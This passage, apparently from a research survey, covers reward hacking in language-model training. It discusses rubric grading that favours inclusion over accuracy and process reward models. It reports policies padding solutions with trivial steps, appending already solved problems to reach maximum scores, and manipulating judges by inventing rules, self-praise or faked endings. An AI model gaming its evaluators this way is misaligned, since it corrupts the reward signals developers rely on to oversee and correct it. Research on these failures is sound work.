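The likely reason is the rubrics' weighting. About 90% of the weight goes to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% to getting facts right or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With those weights, the total score rises by about 13 points despite that decline.

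A rubric for the question about ice shows how this can happen even when every criterion is graded correctly. Suppose it has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine require particular facts, and the tenth requires that the answer contain no false statements. A short, correct answer that includes three of the facts scores 0.4. A long answer that includes eight of them but also claims that trapped air bubbles make ice float scores 0.8, even though it misinforms the reader. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could go wrong.

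This explanation is plausible but unproven. Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses that satisfied more inclusion criteria were longer and contained more claims, but they didn't test what happens when the weights change, and they trained only one policy per setting. Refining rubrics by comparing strong responses, as in *Chasing the Tail*, or adding penalties during training, as Dynalize does, could supply some of the missing criteria.

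They also propose a way to detect when training has stopped helping, without using the panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak grader's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

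### Scoring the steps of a solution

Process reward models can be very useful for choosing among solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which a process reward model chose from 1,860 attempts at each competition mathematics problem and picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. A model that scored only whole solutions picked a correct one for 72.4%.

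The usual accuracy test is ProcessBench, where the evaluator must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared this test with best-of-8 selection, where the evaluator multiplies the step scores within each of eight solutions and keeps the solution with the highest product.

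They labelled the training data in three ways. Human annotators judged each step, or a language model did, or the researchers ran eight attempts to finish the solution from that step and counted it as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The last method is cheap but unreliable. If a step is wrong but attempts from it still reach the right answer 10% of the time, it has a 57% chance of a "correct" label. The results for 7-billion-parameter models were:

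| Source of the step labels | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Eight attempts | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Eight attempts, smaller public dataset | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Attempts and language model agree (released model) | 73.5 | 67.6% |
| No evaluator, most common answer | – | 66.2% |

The first three rows are in opposite orders on the two tests, although the differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small. One reason is that the tests count different things as success. The policy often reaches the right answer through a faulty step, and best-of-8 accuracy counts only the final answer. An evaluator that gives such a solution a low score judges the steps correctly but can lose points in best-of-8. In contrast, a 72-billion-parameter model that scores whole solutions gets only 38.9 on ProcessBench but 68.9% in best-of-8.

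The released model is the best in the table on both tests, so the relationship isn't generally negative. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested six process reward models with two policies, using best-of-$n$ and two kinds of step-by-step search. They also found a positive relationship between ProcessBench scores and results. But Skywork-PRM-7B, which had only a moderate ProcessBench score, came first in four of the six combinations of policy and method. All six combinations were tested on the same set of mathematics problems.

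### Training on step scores

Step scores are riskier as a training reward, because a policy can change the steps. Suppose the reward is the average step score. A five-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.8. If the policy adds five trivial but correct steps, the score rises to 0.9 even though the error remains.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of padding. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and an overall verdict made up 60%, the reward and the number of solution steps kept rising. When the verdict was the whole reward, policies learned to add a different, already solved problem after failing the assigned one. The process reward models then gave the maximum score within 50 to 100 training steps.

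Training an evaluator on correct labels doesn't prevent policies from exploiting it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared a process reward model trained on human step labels with one trained on the same solutions without labels. The second learned from how likely a language model was to mark each step as correct or incorrect. Policies quickly exploited the model trained on human labels. They exploited the other less often and usually less severely. With one small policy, using the model trained without labels led to accuracy 4% higher than training on checked final answers.

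Step scores can still help when the final outcome also counts. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent did better with process rewards than with outcome rewards alone, and it kept improving after the outcome-only agent had stopped. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found more mixed results for a video-editing agent. When the weight on process rewards was fixed, those rewards kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence but often never finished the edit. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept the early guidance and reduced the problem.

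### What is shared with dynamics models and what is new

Like dynamics models, these evaluators can be accurate on a fixed dataset but wrong about the inputs that optimisation finds. The resemblance is closest for process reward models trained on repeated attempts to finish a solution from a given step. Their labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so these reward models are value functions for whichever model made the attempts. A different policy may have a different chance of success from the same step.

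A language model has an additional way to exploit its judge because it writes the text that the judge reads. It can invent rules, praise its own answer or pretend that the response has ended, whereas a planner can find states where a dynamics model is wrong but can't give that model instructions. The language model's text may also fool the stronger judge that researchers use as the ground truth.

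Language also makes some errors easier to find and correct. Developers can read a judge's reasons, notice that it rewards bullet points, and add a criterion in plain words. A dynamics model's errors are numbers, and developers have to work out which ones matter for control.
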